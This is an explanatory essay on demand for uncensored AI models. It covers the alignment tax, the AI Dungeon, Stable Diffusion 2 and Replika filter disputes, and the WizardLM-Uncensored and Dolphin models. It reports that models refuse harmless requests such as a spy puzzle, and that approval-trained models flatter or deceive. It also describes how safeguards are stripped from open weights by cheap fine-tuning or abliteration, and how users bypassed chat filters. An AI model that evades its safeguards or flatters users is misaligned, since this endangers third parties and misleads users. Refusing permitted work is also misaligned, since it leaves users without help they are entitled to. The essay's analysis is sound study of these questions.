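# Demand for unrestricted AI models and the cheap removal of safeguards from open weights

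## The claim that competition removes safety measures users dislike

A large language model generates text using its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Most people use hosted models, which they reach through a company's app or website. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, where it can monitor how people use the model and change it at any time. Other developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and alter them. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, puts the lag at only several months.

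Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up whatever the text contains, including chemistry, malware and pornography. In the second, the developer trains it further on human judgements of good and bad answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. The part that teaches it to decline is called safety training, and an answer that declines is called a refusal. Providers of hosted models usually also filter inputs and outputs and monitor for misuse. They combine these layers because no single one works reliably, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents.

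Safety training changes how a model responds without deleting much of what it knows. Someone who has the weights can therefore produce an uncensored model by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little more on a small set of examples. They can also edit the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusals, a technique called abliteration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how researchers reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer cannot take back public weights, so its only defence is to make them hard to alter before release. This property is called tamper resistance, and methods for achieving it are still immature. Users of hosted models don't have the weights, so they mostly rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers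 its developer trained it to refuse.

Many people want models that refuse less, and some of them make or download uncensored ones. This interests people who study AI safety because of an older prediction that competition will remove any safety measure users think makes a product worse. Uncensored models look like an early test of this, but how good a test they are depends on what the prediction covers.

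### The competitiveness requirement

Paul Christiano, a researcher who went on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, set out the reasoning in 2016 and 2017. He argued that developers can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system, since they can always build a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much they give up by doing so. Suppose they can build a very capable system but can control it only by making it less capable. They might all agree to use the less capable version, but each would then gain by cheating, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few cheats could overtake the honest majority. Regulation might hold the agreement together, though Christiano expected enforcement to be difficult within one country and harder between countries, because a cautious country would risk falling behind a less cautious one.

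From this Christiano drew a standard, the competitiveness requirement, for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A safe system should be about as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. He allowed some overhead, provided that the share of resources going to alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. In a later interview with Daniel Filan (2021), host of the AXRP podcast, he still worried that people who dislike where AI is heading have no good way to opt out if nothing else gets work done as efficiently.

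The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, computing and lost performance in that cost, as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If alignment removes all of the performance, people must choose between an unaligned system and none. For the cases in between, Christiano suggested either persuading people to pay the tax or doing research to lower it.

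Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. Leike suggested measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. A development tax consists of staff, computing and payments for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The third tax is delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

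Leike also put the forecast in commercial terms. If several companies start with equally good models and one model has a performance tax on something customers care about, those customers have an incentive to switch to a rival without it. He thought software developers who rent models by the request could switch so easily that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. He gave the example of image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike called this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download, which could by itself explain much of its wider use.

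Developers may remove safety measures that users dislike even without competition. Leike noted that a monopolist also loses money on a weaker or later product, and Christiano once guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without rivalry, because people want to be richer next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

### Three kinds of safety measure

"Safety" covers measures that users experience very differently, and the forecast does not apply to them equally.

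A protective refusal stops a user from getting something that could hurt someone else, such as instructions for a bomb or a sexual image of a classmate. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and recognized that these criteria would conflict in such cases. The refusal burdens the user but benefits strangers, and an unregulated market tends to supply too little of anything that does this. The usual comparison is the exhaust filter on a car. Models also refuse requests to protect users from themselves or the company from embarrassment, and they mistakenly refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Someone who downloads an uncensored model may be trying to avoid any of these refusals.

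Instruction-following measures make the model do what the user wants. Christiano used this sense of alignment when he told Filan that an aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". Customers and safety researchers want much the same thing from these measures, and the alignment tax can be negative. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. Human raters also preferred, on average, a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. Leike warned that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry their own tax.

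The best-known early measurement of the alignment tax has the same gap. Askell and colleagues gave models of various sizes a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights did noticeably better. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The researchers concluded that the alignment tax is small for large models, but cautioned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with anything harmful, and a programming test contains little to refuse. The result is therefore encouraging about instruction-following but provides little evidence about refusals.

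Customer demand can't fully ensure even that models follow instructions, because customers can only reward what they notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training that relies too heavily on human approval can produce models that flatter or deceive. A customer who enjoys the flattery has no reason to switch to another model.

Developer controls are measures that a company applies to its own work and that users rarely see, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the weights against theft, and monitoring for misuse. Several large developers have published frameworks that commit them to stronger controls once a model crosses some threshold, for instance the ability to give novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 several of them strengthened safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further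 testing would show that their models had crossed a threshold. Competition puts pressure on these controls because they add expense and delay, rather than because they drive users away. Some controls do affect users directly, though, since a monitor that closes an account or a filter that blocks an answer feels to the user like a refusal.

Demand for unrestricted models is therefore direct evidence only about refusals that protect other people. Overwhelming demand would show that people will not voluntarily accept limits that serve others. It would not show that they would accept a model that ignores their own instructions, which is closer to what worried Christiano, or that developers will skip their tests. Those conclusions also assume that whatever makes a company give up its refusals would make it give up its other safety measures.

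### When a user switches and when a developer loosens

The forecast runs together two decisions that different people make. A user leaves a mainstream model when

*value of the refused answers > cost of removal + lost capability + lost convenience.*

The difficulty of removing safeguards has a limited effect on whether users switch, because one person can do it and upload the result for everyone else to download. Users who switch still have to accept a weaker model than the best hosted one, and either run it on their own hardware or find a small company that will host it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they value the answers that mainstream models refuse to give. Those answers matter little to someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails and meets a refusal twice a year, but a lot to a crime novelist, a security tester or someone after illegal material. Very few people may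 therefore switch even though safeguards are easy to remove. Some of those who do will keep the mainstream model for work and use the other one at night, in which case the mainstream company may lose no subscriptions.

A developer loosens its own model when

*revenue it would keep > expected legal, reputational and business cost of loosening.*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 million users, each worth $50 a year, and that 2% of them would leave over refusals. Losing those 2 million users would cost $100 million a year, which is the most that loosening its restrictions could save. Suppose also that loosening them brings a 10% chance each year of a scandal, lawsuit or lost contract costing $2 billion. The expected cost is $200 million a year, so the company keeps the restrictions. If the chance is 3%, the expected cost is $60 million and the company loosens them. The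 break-even chance is 5%, and no executive could confidently estimate whether the real chance is above or below that.

Companies can also loosen some policies and keep others. Suppose three-quarters of the departing users in the same invented company want adult fiction, and allowing it has an expected cost of $30 million. The company can keep $75 million a year by allowing only that. It would still refuse requests about weapons, because few customers mind those refusals and dropping them would be very expensive. Anyone counting loosened policies would conclude that the forecast was correct, even though the measures that matter most to third parties had survived.

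A company's size also affects the trade-off between safety and performance. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with an established company and a newcomer. Each trains a simple statistical predictor and chooses how to split its data between examples labelled for performance and examples labelled for safety. Each maximises performance while keeping safety violations below a ceiling above which its reputation suffers. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume a stricter ceiling for the established company because the public and regulators watch it more closely. As a result, in the model, a newcomer with a finite amount of data can match the performance of an established company with an infinite amount. When the established company's data is finite but large, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly than the established company's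 dataset. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two ceilings get closer.

This is a theorem about linear regression that assumes the difference in scrutiny, so it isn't evidence that any customer has switched. It does make the forecast more specific. Newcomers would be expected to loosen their safety measures first, while companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose assistants each had hundreds of millions of users by 2024, would run their models as close as they dare to the limit of what the public and regulators tolerate. A large company would go further only if the public or regulators became more tolerant.

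### Five questions for each case

Five questions put these distinctions to work on an actual product or model.

| Question | Supports the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the safeguard gone? | Ordinary paying customers, for lawful purposes | A small group, or people whose custom no mainstream company wants |
| What did removal cost? | So little that ordinary users could do it or download the result | Enough money, skill or legal risk to deter most people |
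| What capability did the model lose? | Little or none | Enough that users gave up quality to escape refusals |
| How many people switched? | A share large enough to hurt the original developer | Many downloads but little sustained use, or people who kept both |
| Did developers loosen their own models? | Yes, after losing customers over refusals | No, or for reasons unconnected with lost customers |

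Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. Cheap removal and undamaged capability show only that people could leave. The last two questions concern what people and companies did, and the last is the hardest to interpret, because a developer can refuse fewer requests without protecting anyone less. If its model has learned to tell a nurse's question about overdoses from a poisoner's, the developer has lowered the alignment tax, as Christiano hoped research would. The developer's motive and the kind of request it stops refusing therefore matter as much as the number of refusals. The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a company that tightened its rules, lost paying customers as a result and kept the rules anyway.

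## Three products that tightened their filters: AI Dungeon, Stable Diffusion 2 and Replika

Between 2021 and 2023, three companies tightened the rules on sexual content in products that already had devoted users. Latitude did so in the text game AI Dungeon, Stability AI in the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Luka in the companion chatbot Replika. Users protested each time, and the company partly backed down within four months. This appears to support the forecast, but how strongly depends on which restrictions the companies dropped and whether many users had left.

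### AI Dungeon, April 2021

In AI Dungeon the player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 on a model whose weights OpenAI had published. Six weeks later the game had over a million players, according to Utah Business. In July 2020 Latitude added OpenAI's much stronger GPT-3, which it could only rent from OpenAI. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Sexual stories became one of the game's main attractions.

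OpenAI and Latitude gave different accounts of who first raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had caught players prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it had asked Latitude to act at once. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, Latitude said it had noticed such stories among those players had published and had raised the matter with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then banned this material in its content policy, which Latitude supported, and told the company to either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude built its own because it feared OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

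Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling anyone. Players began to see a message saying the AI didn't know what to say, and Latitude explained the change in a blog post the next day. The filter misfired badly, flagging even an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, players said it had also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word, and had stopped a mother in a story from hugging her children goodbye. It also missed some stories it should have caught.

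False alarms also exposed private stories to Latitude's staff, who reviewed flagged stories and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. The software banned some players by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the game had written. Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model both contained the kind of material the filter was meant to block, and the game sometimes produced it unprompted.

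In the middle of this, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had let him read every story in the game. He had downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, and 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting explicit content. Matching words is a crude measure, but the result helps explain why so many players were alarmed that strangers might read their stories.

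Most public complaints were about these errors and intrusions, and the fear that the ban would grow. One player wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules would keep expanding. Any players who wanted the banned material had good reason not to say so in public, so we can't tell from the complaints how many there were.

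The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within about three weeks. Players were deliberately driving the rating down, so it is a better measure of their anger than of how many left. The growth of a rival is better evidence of departures. NovelAI, a new storytelling service that promised encryption and no censorship, gathered over 6,000 members on its Discord server within days, before it had a product to test. It opened in mid-June; NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) gives 16 June as the anniversary. CoreWeave, which rented it computing power, reported 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers after about three months.

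Those figures come from a supplier's marketing, and some of the subscribers may never have played AI Dungeon. The figures are still large compared with the roughly 20,000 daily players listed for AI Dungeon on OpenAI's website. The new subscribers also accepted a weaker model. NovelAI was then using a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and short stories, and GPT-J is an open-weight model about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3. NovelAI made switching easier by letting people load their old story files and continue them.

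In August 2021, Latitude stopped human review of private stories and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes. When a player's request tripped OpenAI's filter, the game began sending the request to one of Latitude's own models, which was slower, instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on any one supplier.

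According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude doesn't moderate unpublished solo play, but the model has limits intended to stop it from promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several replies to each input and shows one that passes the filter. Players who run into the limit aren't penalized, and no human reads their text.

Latitude ended the surveillance, the bans and much of the overblocking, but kept the prohibition that had started the dispute. OpenAI didn't relax its policy on such material either, and it lost some of the game's traffic to models it didn't control.

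### Stable Diffusion 2, November 2022

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. The first versions were trained on a very large collection of online images, indexed by the nonprofit LAION, that included pornography. A separate program checked the output for nudity, but anyone running the model at home could leave it out. Version 1.5 was released on 20 October 2022.

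Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November, as The Verge (2022) reported. For this version, the company ran an adult-content filter over the training images and discarded those the filter caught. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued on Discord that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.) A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, and nobody can monitor what people do with weights on their own computers. Fortune (2022) reported that he saw a choice between blocking pictures of children and blocking pornographic ones.

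An image model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly, so someone has to train it on the missing material to undo this safeguard. A chatbot's safety training, by contrast, leaves the restricted knowledge in the model.

The filter also threw out many innocent photographs of people, which Stability AI had meant to keep. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) concedes that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although buildings, interiors and landscapes improved. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that converts a written prompt into numbers that steer the picture. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned the names of many artists and celebrities, while LAION's replacement recognized far fewer. Prompts that asked for the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name users constantly used,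 stopped working.

Many users saw these changes as censorship. Artnet News quoted one who asked what had happened to the model being "a snapshot of the internet". Mostaque replied that he had not deliberately removed any artists. A group called Unstable Diffusion, which made pornographic images, planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Mostaque reminded critics that they could fine-tune adult material back in, and compared the released model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings.

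Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, thirteen days after 2.0. It had trained 2.0 further on images selected with a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but wrongly discarded fewer other pictures. The company said it had listened to its users. The new version was better at depicting people and anatomy, and many old prompts worked again. Stability AI had made the safety measure less of a drawback for users who didn't want pornography, which is how Christiano hoped developers would respond to an alignment tax.

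The filtering reduced explicit output. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures and had three versions of Stable Diffusion generate ten images for each. An automatic checker flagged about 21% of the images from version 1.5, 14% of those from 2.1 and 11% of those from XL, a larger model released in July 2023. Version 2.1 still produced nudes in response to some prompts about art. Wu and colleagues didn't test version 2.0, so their figures don't measure the effect of loosening the filter for 2.1. Stability AI hasn't disclosed how it filtered the data for XL.

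Many people kept using version 1.5. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that it still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, while Flux, a much newer rival, had 1.1 million. Automated systems also download models, so these aren't counts of people. Hobbyists on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also favored version 1.5. They publish add-ons, small files that teach an existing model a new character or style, and 41% of the add-ons in the *ImageGem* (2025) dataset were for version 1.5. Another 31% were for a community model called Pony, 12% for XL and 9% for Flux. The other 33 base models in the dataset, including any version 2 release, shared the remaining 7%.

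Some users rejected version 2 because they wanted pornography, but it had also lost artists' styles and broken prompts that people had spent months refining. Once hobbyists had made thousands of add-ons for version 1.5, the add-ons gave users another reason to stay with it. Computing requirements can't explain the rejection, because the main image-making component is the same size in versions 1.5 and 2.1.

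XL produced fewer explicit images than 2.1 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, yet users adopted it in large numbers because it drew much better pictures. Filtering alone therefore didn't make a model unpopular. Some of XL's users did add the missing material back. Pony, for example, is a heavily retrained offshoot of XL that people use for explicit cartoons, among other things.

The demand also extended well beyond artists annoyed by a clumsy filter. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million images posted to Civitai and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The rise is steep, but 80% overstates the share of pornography because the site's ratings count suggestive pictures as well as explicit ones, and such classifiers tend to mislabel images of women.

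Some of this demand harms identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, nearly all on Civitai, that imitated real individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the roughly 2,000 variants the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Making a variant took about fifteen minutes on a good home computer.

The worst use of version 1.5 is generating child sexual abuse material, which Mostaque had given as his reason for the filter. A case study about the child-protection organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), reported that models derived from version 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating such material in dark-web communities. By then Stability AI had been filtering its training data for two years.

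### Replika, February 2023

One of the AI Dungeon players who spoke to Vice in 2021 had started with Replika, where he could be rude or angry without feeling judged. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is a companion chatbot that users name and talk to over months or years. Luka advertised that paying subscribers could make the relationship romantic and exchange sexual messages with the chatbot. By early 2023, some users were complaining that it made sexual advances they didn't want.

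On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that Replika had no real age check and exposed children and emotionally vulnerable people to unsuitable conversations. Within days, users in many countries found that their companions deflected sexual messages. The order applied only in Italy, so it can't fully explain a worldwide change, and how much it contributed is unclear. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, defended the new limits as a safety measure.

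Users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Kuyda announced that only people who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version of the chatbot. Kuyda had said that month that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers. Luka thus restored the feature to people who had already paid for it or grown attached to it, and gave up any revenue from offering it to newcomers.

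In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues treated the episode as a natural experiment, comparing posts on the Replika forum before and after the removal. They then ran surveys and experiments to find out why the change had hurt so much. Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Users also reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend.

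The study explains why the reaction was so intense, but it provides little evidence about the size of the market for erotic chatbots. People who post on a forum are more attached than the average customer, and users who grieved or thought less of the new version did not necessarily cancel their subscriptions. The findings also suggest that the loss of continuity caused much of the harm, so a company that had refused sexual conversation from the beginning might have met far less anger.

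In 2025, after Luka had restored the feature, the Italian regulator fined the company €5 million, in part because Replika still lacked an adequate age check.

### Character.AI, which kept its filter

Character.AI's website, which lets people create and talk to fictional characters, opened to the public in September 2022. It blocked pornographic conversations from early on, and many users hated this. They traded tricks for getting past the filter, and petitions against it collected tens of thousands of signatures. The company refused to remove the filter.

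Character.AI grew despite its filter. Its phone app had about 1.7 million installations in its first week in May 2023, and by 2024 the company reported around 20 million users a month. Other sites, including Janitor AI, sought users who wanted content that Character.AI didn't allow. Character.AI might have grown faster without the filter, and nobody outside the company can tell how many subscriptions it lost because of it. But anger on its own forums was evidently a poor guide to whether most users would leave.

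Character.AI's later restrictions deliberately excluded some users. In October 2024 the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with one of its characters. Character.AI gave teenagers a more restrictive model that December. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and the ban took effect on 25 November. The company then reported about 20 million monthly users and said that under a tenth of them were minors. It may therefore have given up more than a million users, under pressure from courts, regulators and the press. In the developer's calculation from the previous section, the expected legal and reputational losses from loosening had grown larger than the revenue.

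### Keeping the old weights or depending on the provider

Stable Diffusion users could keep running the old version on their own computers after version 2 came out, so the stricter filter affected only people who chose to upgrade. Those who wanted pornography could use version 1.5 or retrain a newer model without Stability AI changing its policy. This eased the pressure on the company, which could fix its clumsy filter and still leave pornography out. A count of developers who loosened their rules would show almost no change here, even though the safeguard failed to reach the users it was meant for.

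When Luka changed Replika, everyone lost the old version at once, including people who had paid for a year in advance. A Replika companion consisted of Luka's model and a history stored on Luka's servers. No competitor could reproduce it, so users who wanted their companion back had to persuade Luka. The same control let Luka later restore the old behaviour for some customers and withhold it from others, which no publisher of open weights can do.

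AI Dungeon falls between the two. Its players depended on Latitude, but a story is only text and easy to move to another service, so they could realistically leave once an open-weight model could write tolerable fiction. Latitude depended on OpenAI in a similar way, and it too responded by finding other models.

The difference matters most when a developer learns that a released model is doing harm. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the LAION collection. The group urged websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, since many people already had copies.

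Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users uploaded it again, and it was still among the most downloaded image models on the site when Hawkins and colleagues published their count in May 2025.

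## The first uncensored chat models: WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin

Stable Diffusion users had altered the model's published weights so that it could generate kinds of images Stability AI had filtered out. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists began doing something similar with chatbots. These models still contained the restricted information and had often learned to refuse by accident.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

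OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA language models, and the weights soon leaked to the public. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, so anyone who wanted to turn it into a chatbot like ChatGPT had to fine-tune it on thousands of sample requests with good answers. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so most groups collected answers from ChatGPT instead. Some of those answers were refusals, and the new models learned from them when to refuse and how to word it, even if nobody on the project had decided that they should.

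Some of the copied refusals were responses to harmless requests. One example in the training data for WizardLM, an early open chat model, is a puzzle in which a spy must hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The sample answer is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal and unethical. On Hugging Face, a user of Vicuna, another early model, asked why all these models were "lobotomized". Other users were already sharing versions trained on filtered data.

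Eric Hartford, a software engineer laid off by Microsoft in 2022, described on his blog in March 2023 his search for the most powerful AI he could customize and run on his new graphics card. The New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had dazzled him, then frustrated him by declining some questions on ethical grounds. In May he released WizardLM-Uncensored. To make it, he stripped WizardLM's training examples of refusals and answers he considered biased, then repeated the original training. He estimated that the smallest version took about 26 hours to train on one rented server.

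The model still refused some requests. In the Times's tests it wouldn't explain how to build a bomb, though it suggested ways to harm people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar requests. Hartford's filter may have missed some examples, or LLaMA may have learned to decline such questions from the ordinary text it was trained on.

### Hartford's arguments

Hartford gave his reasons that month in an essay, *Uncensored Models*. He thought OpenAI's choices were pretty good for general purposes and that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he noted that refusing gives a company legal and political protection. But he objected to the same refusals in a model he ran himself.

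His most practical argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, and many models then wouldn't help to write them. Such refusals are badly targeted. A murder scene doesn't teach anyone to kill, so a developer can train its model to write one without putting strangers at risk. Hartford also tested his model by asking it to insult him as foully as possible, which ChatGPT had refused to do. A refusal like that protects only OpenAI's image.

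Erotic role-play, another of his examples, is more a matter of company policy than of training, because a model may recognize the request correctly and a company can decide to allow it for adults.

Hartford's third example, curiosity about bombs, is much harder to accommodate. He argued that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one. He is right about nearly everyone who asks, but a curious person and a dangerous one can type the same question and use the same answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask and ten of them intend to build a bomb. Refusing them all frustrates 999,990 harmless people to hinder ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the ten could do and whether the model would help them more than a library or search engine would. Better training can't remove this trade-off, because the model has only the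 words of the question to go on.

The volunteers behind Open Assistant, another chatbot released that spring, were split between these two kinds of complaint. Their first safety system blocked some legitimate questions, and the project's leaders began refining it. Others involved questioned whether the model should have any limits at all. One of them said on Discord that it should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to. He explained that he chose an offensive example because he opposed all arbitrary limits.

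Hartford also objected to the models' cultural and political slant. He wrote that ChatGPT's answers broadly followed American law and popular culture, with a liberal and progressive bias, and he thought every interest group deserved its own model. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, he said that Planned Parenthood and Catholic community services should each be able to have their own AI. Developers could meet part of this complaint by making a model more even-handed or letting users choose its outlook. His argument also supports different refusals rather than none, since a Catholic charity would presumably want its model to decline some requests that ChatGPT accepts. These groups disagree far more about abortion than about bombs, so their differences give little reason to remove the refusals that protect other people.

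Hartford found his human critics shrill, so he asked GPT-4 to write objections to uncensored models and published them in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. One objection was that a hate group might want an uncensored model too. He then had GPT-4 write a defence, which left extremists to law enforcement. Relying on law enforcement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because nobody else can see what a person asks a model on a private computer.

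Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but one of Hartford's readers asked how he could identify a biased answer without applying a bias of his own. 404 Media's informal tests suggest that the reader had a point. When its reporter asked why some races had lower IQs than others, ChatGPT refused to answer. Removing the refusals had made both of Hartford's models answer, but they contradicted each other. WizardLM-Uncensored said there was "some evidence" on the matter, while Dolphin, his next model, called such claims myths.

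Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who released a tool in 2025 that automatically removes refusals, objects to anyone making these choices centrally. In an NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he argued that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Retraining ChatGPT to be fairer wouldn't resolve his objection, because OpenAI would still be doing the retraining.

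Hartford also argued from ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, pointing out that his toaster, car, lighter and knife already do. Someone who holds this view would object to correct refusals as much as to mistaken ones. His group, now called Quixi AI, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, a play on the American right to bear arms.

But owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to remove its exhaust filter. A word processor might have been a better comparison for Hartford's model, since it types whatever its owner wants and nobody expects it to refuse. That comparison is weaker if the model supplies dangerous knowledge that its owner doesn't already have. Even if Hartford is right that owners should be free to alter a model, it doesn't follow that any company must publish an unrestricted one. Like Stability AI, WizardLM's developers had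 little commercial reason to respond to users who could alter the model themselves.

Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, offered a related defence to the Times. He said he could keep 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive and nobody would care until he got one into a reputable publication. The argument holds for propaganda, which needs an audience, but not for instructions, which can do harm with a single reader.

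Hartford's remaining argument is technical. People who want to add their own rules, he wrote, must start with a model that follows instructions but has no rules yet. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI had made much the same point with his pizza base analogy. Some companies want such a starting point. In an article reposted by Low (2024), Jerry Meng, whose company Kindroid sells AI companions, said that starting without guardrails gives users the most freedom to define a companion's personality.

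Hartford overstated the need for an unaligned base, since further fine-tuning can also override the rules a model already has, but he seems to have been right that people can add rules afterwards. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tested a method that is roughly abliteration in reverse. The Dolphin models refused so little that they needed an instruction to reject harmful requests before there was a refusal signal to strengthen. After the edit, they refused many more harmful requests, and one built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused all of those in the test. The edited models still complied with harmless requests and were no less useful on the other tests.

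Providers can add the rules back, but they have to want to. Hartford told 404 Media that he didn't oppose alignment but believed it belonged "in the hands of the service providers". A charity that runs a public chatbot has good reasons to add rules. Someone who downloads a model for private use is both provider and user, so they alone decide whether to add rules that would restrict them. Hartford's proposal would therefore keep the rules that protect a provider's reputation, but private users would decide whether to add the ones that protect other people.

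### How Dolphin spread

Hartford announced his next project in *Dolphin* (2023), published on 2 July, the same day as the Times article. Microsoft researchers had trained a model called Orca on detailed explanations written by GPT-4, but they hadn't released the training data. To recreate it, Hartford and a group of volunteers assembled about 4.5 million answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and filtered out refusals, evasions and what they regarded as bias. Hartford planned to train several open-weight models on this data, which he licensed for commercial use.

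The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing through a grant to Hartford, of undisclosed size, and took no share in the project. Hartford said the firm's only condition was a say in whether he thanked it publicly. He therefore didn't need customers to recover the cost of training, and a project like his can survive on very little demand.

Hartford began releasing Dolphin versions of new models shortly after the originals came out. In December 2023, DailyAI reported that he had released a Dolphin version of Mixtral about a week after the French company Mistral published the model. In July 2024, a member of a computer security mailing list wrote that many people, himself included, would pay extra for an uncensored ChatGPT. Jason (2024) replied that Dolphin-style versions of Mistral's newest model were almost certainly coming soon.

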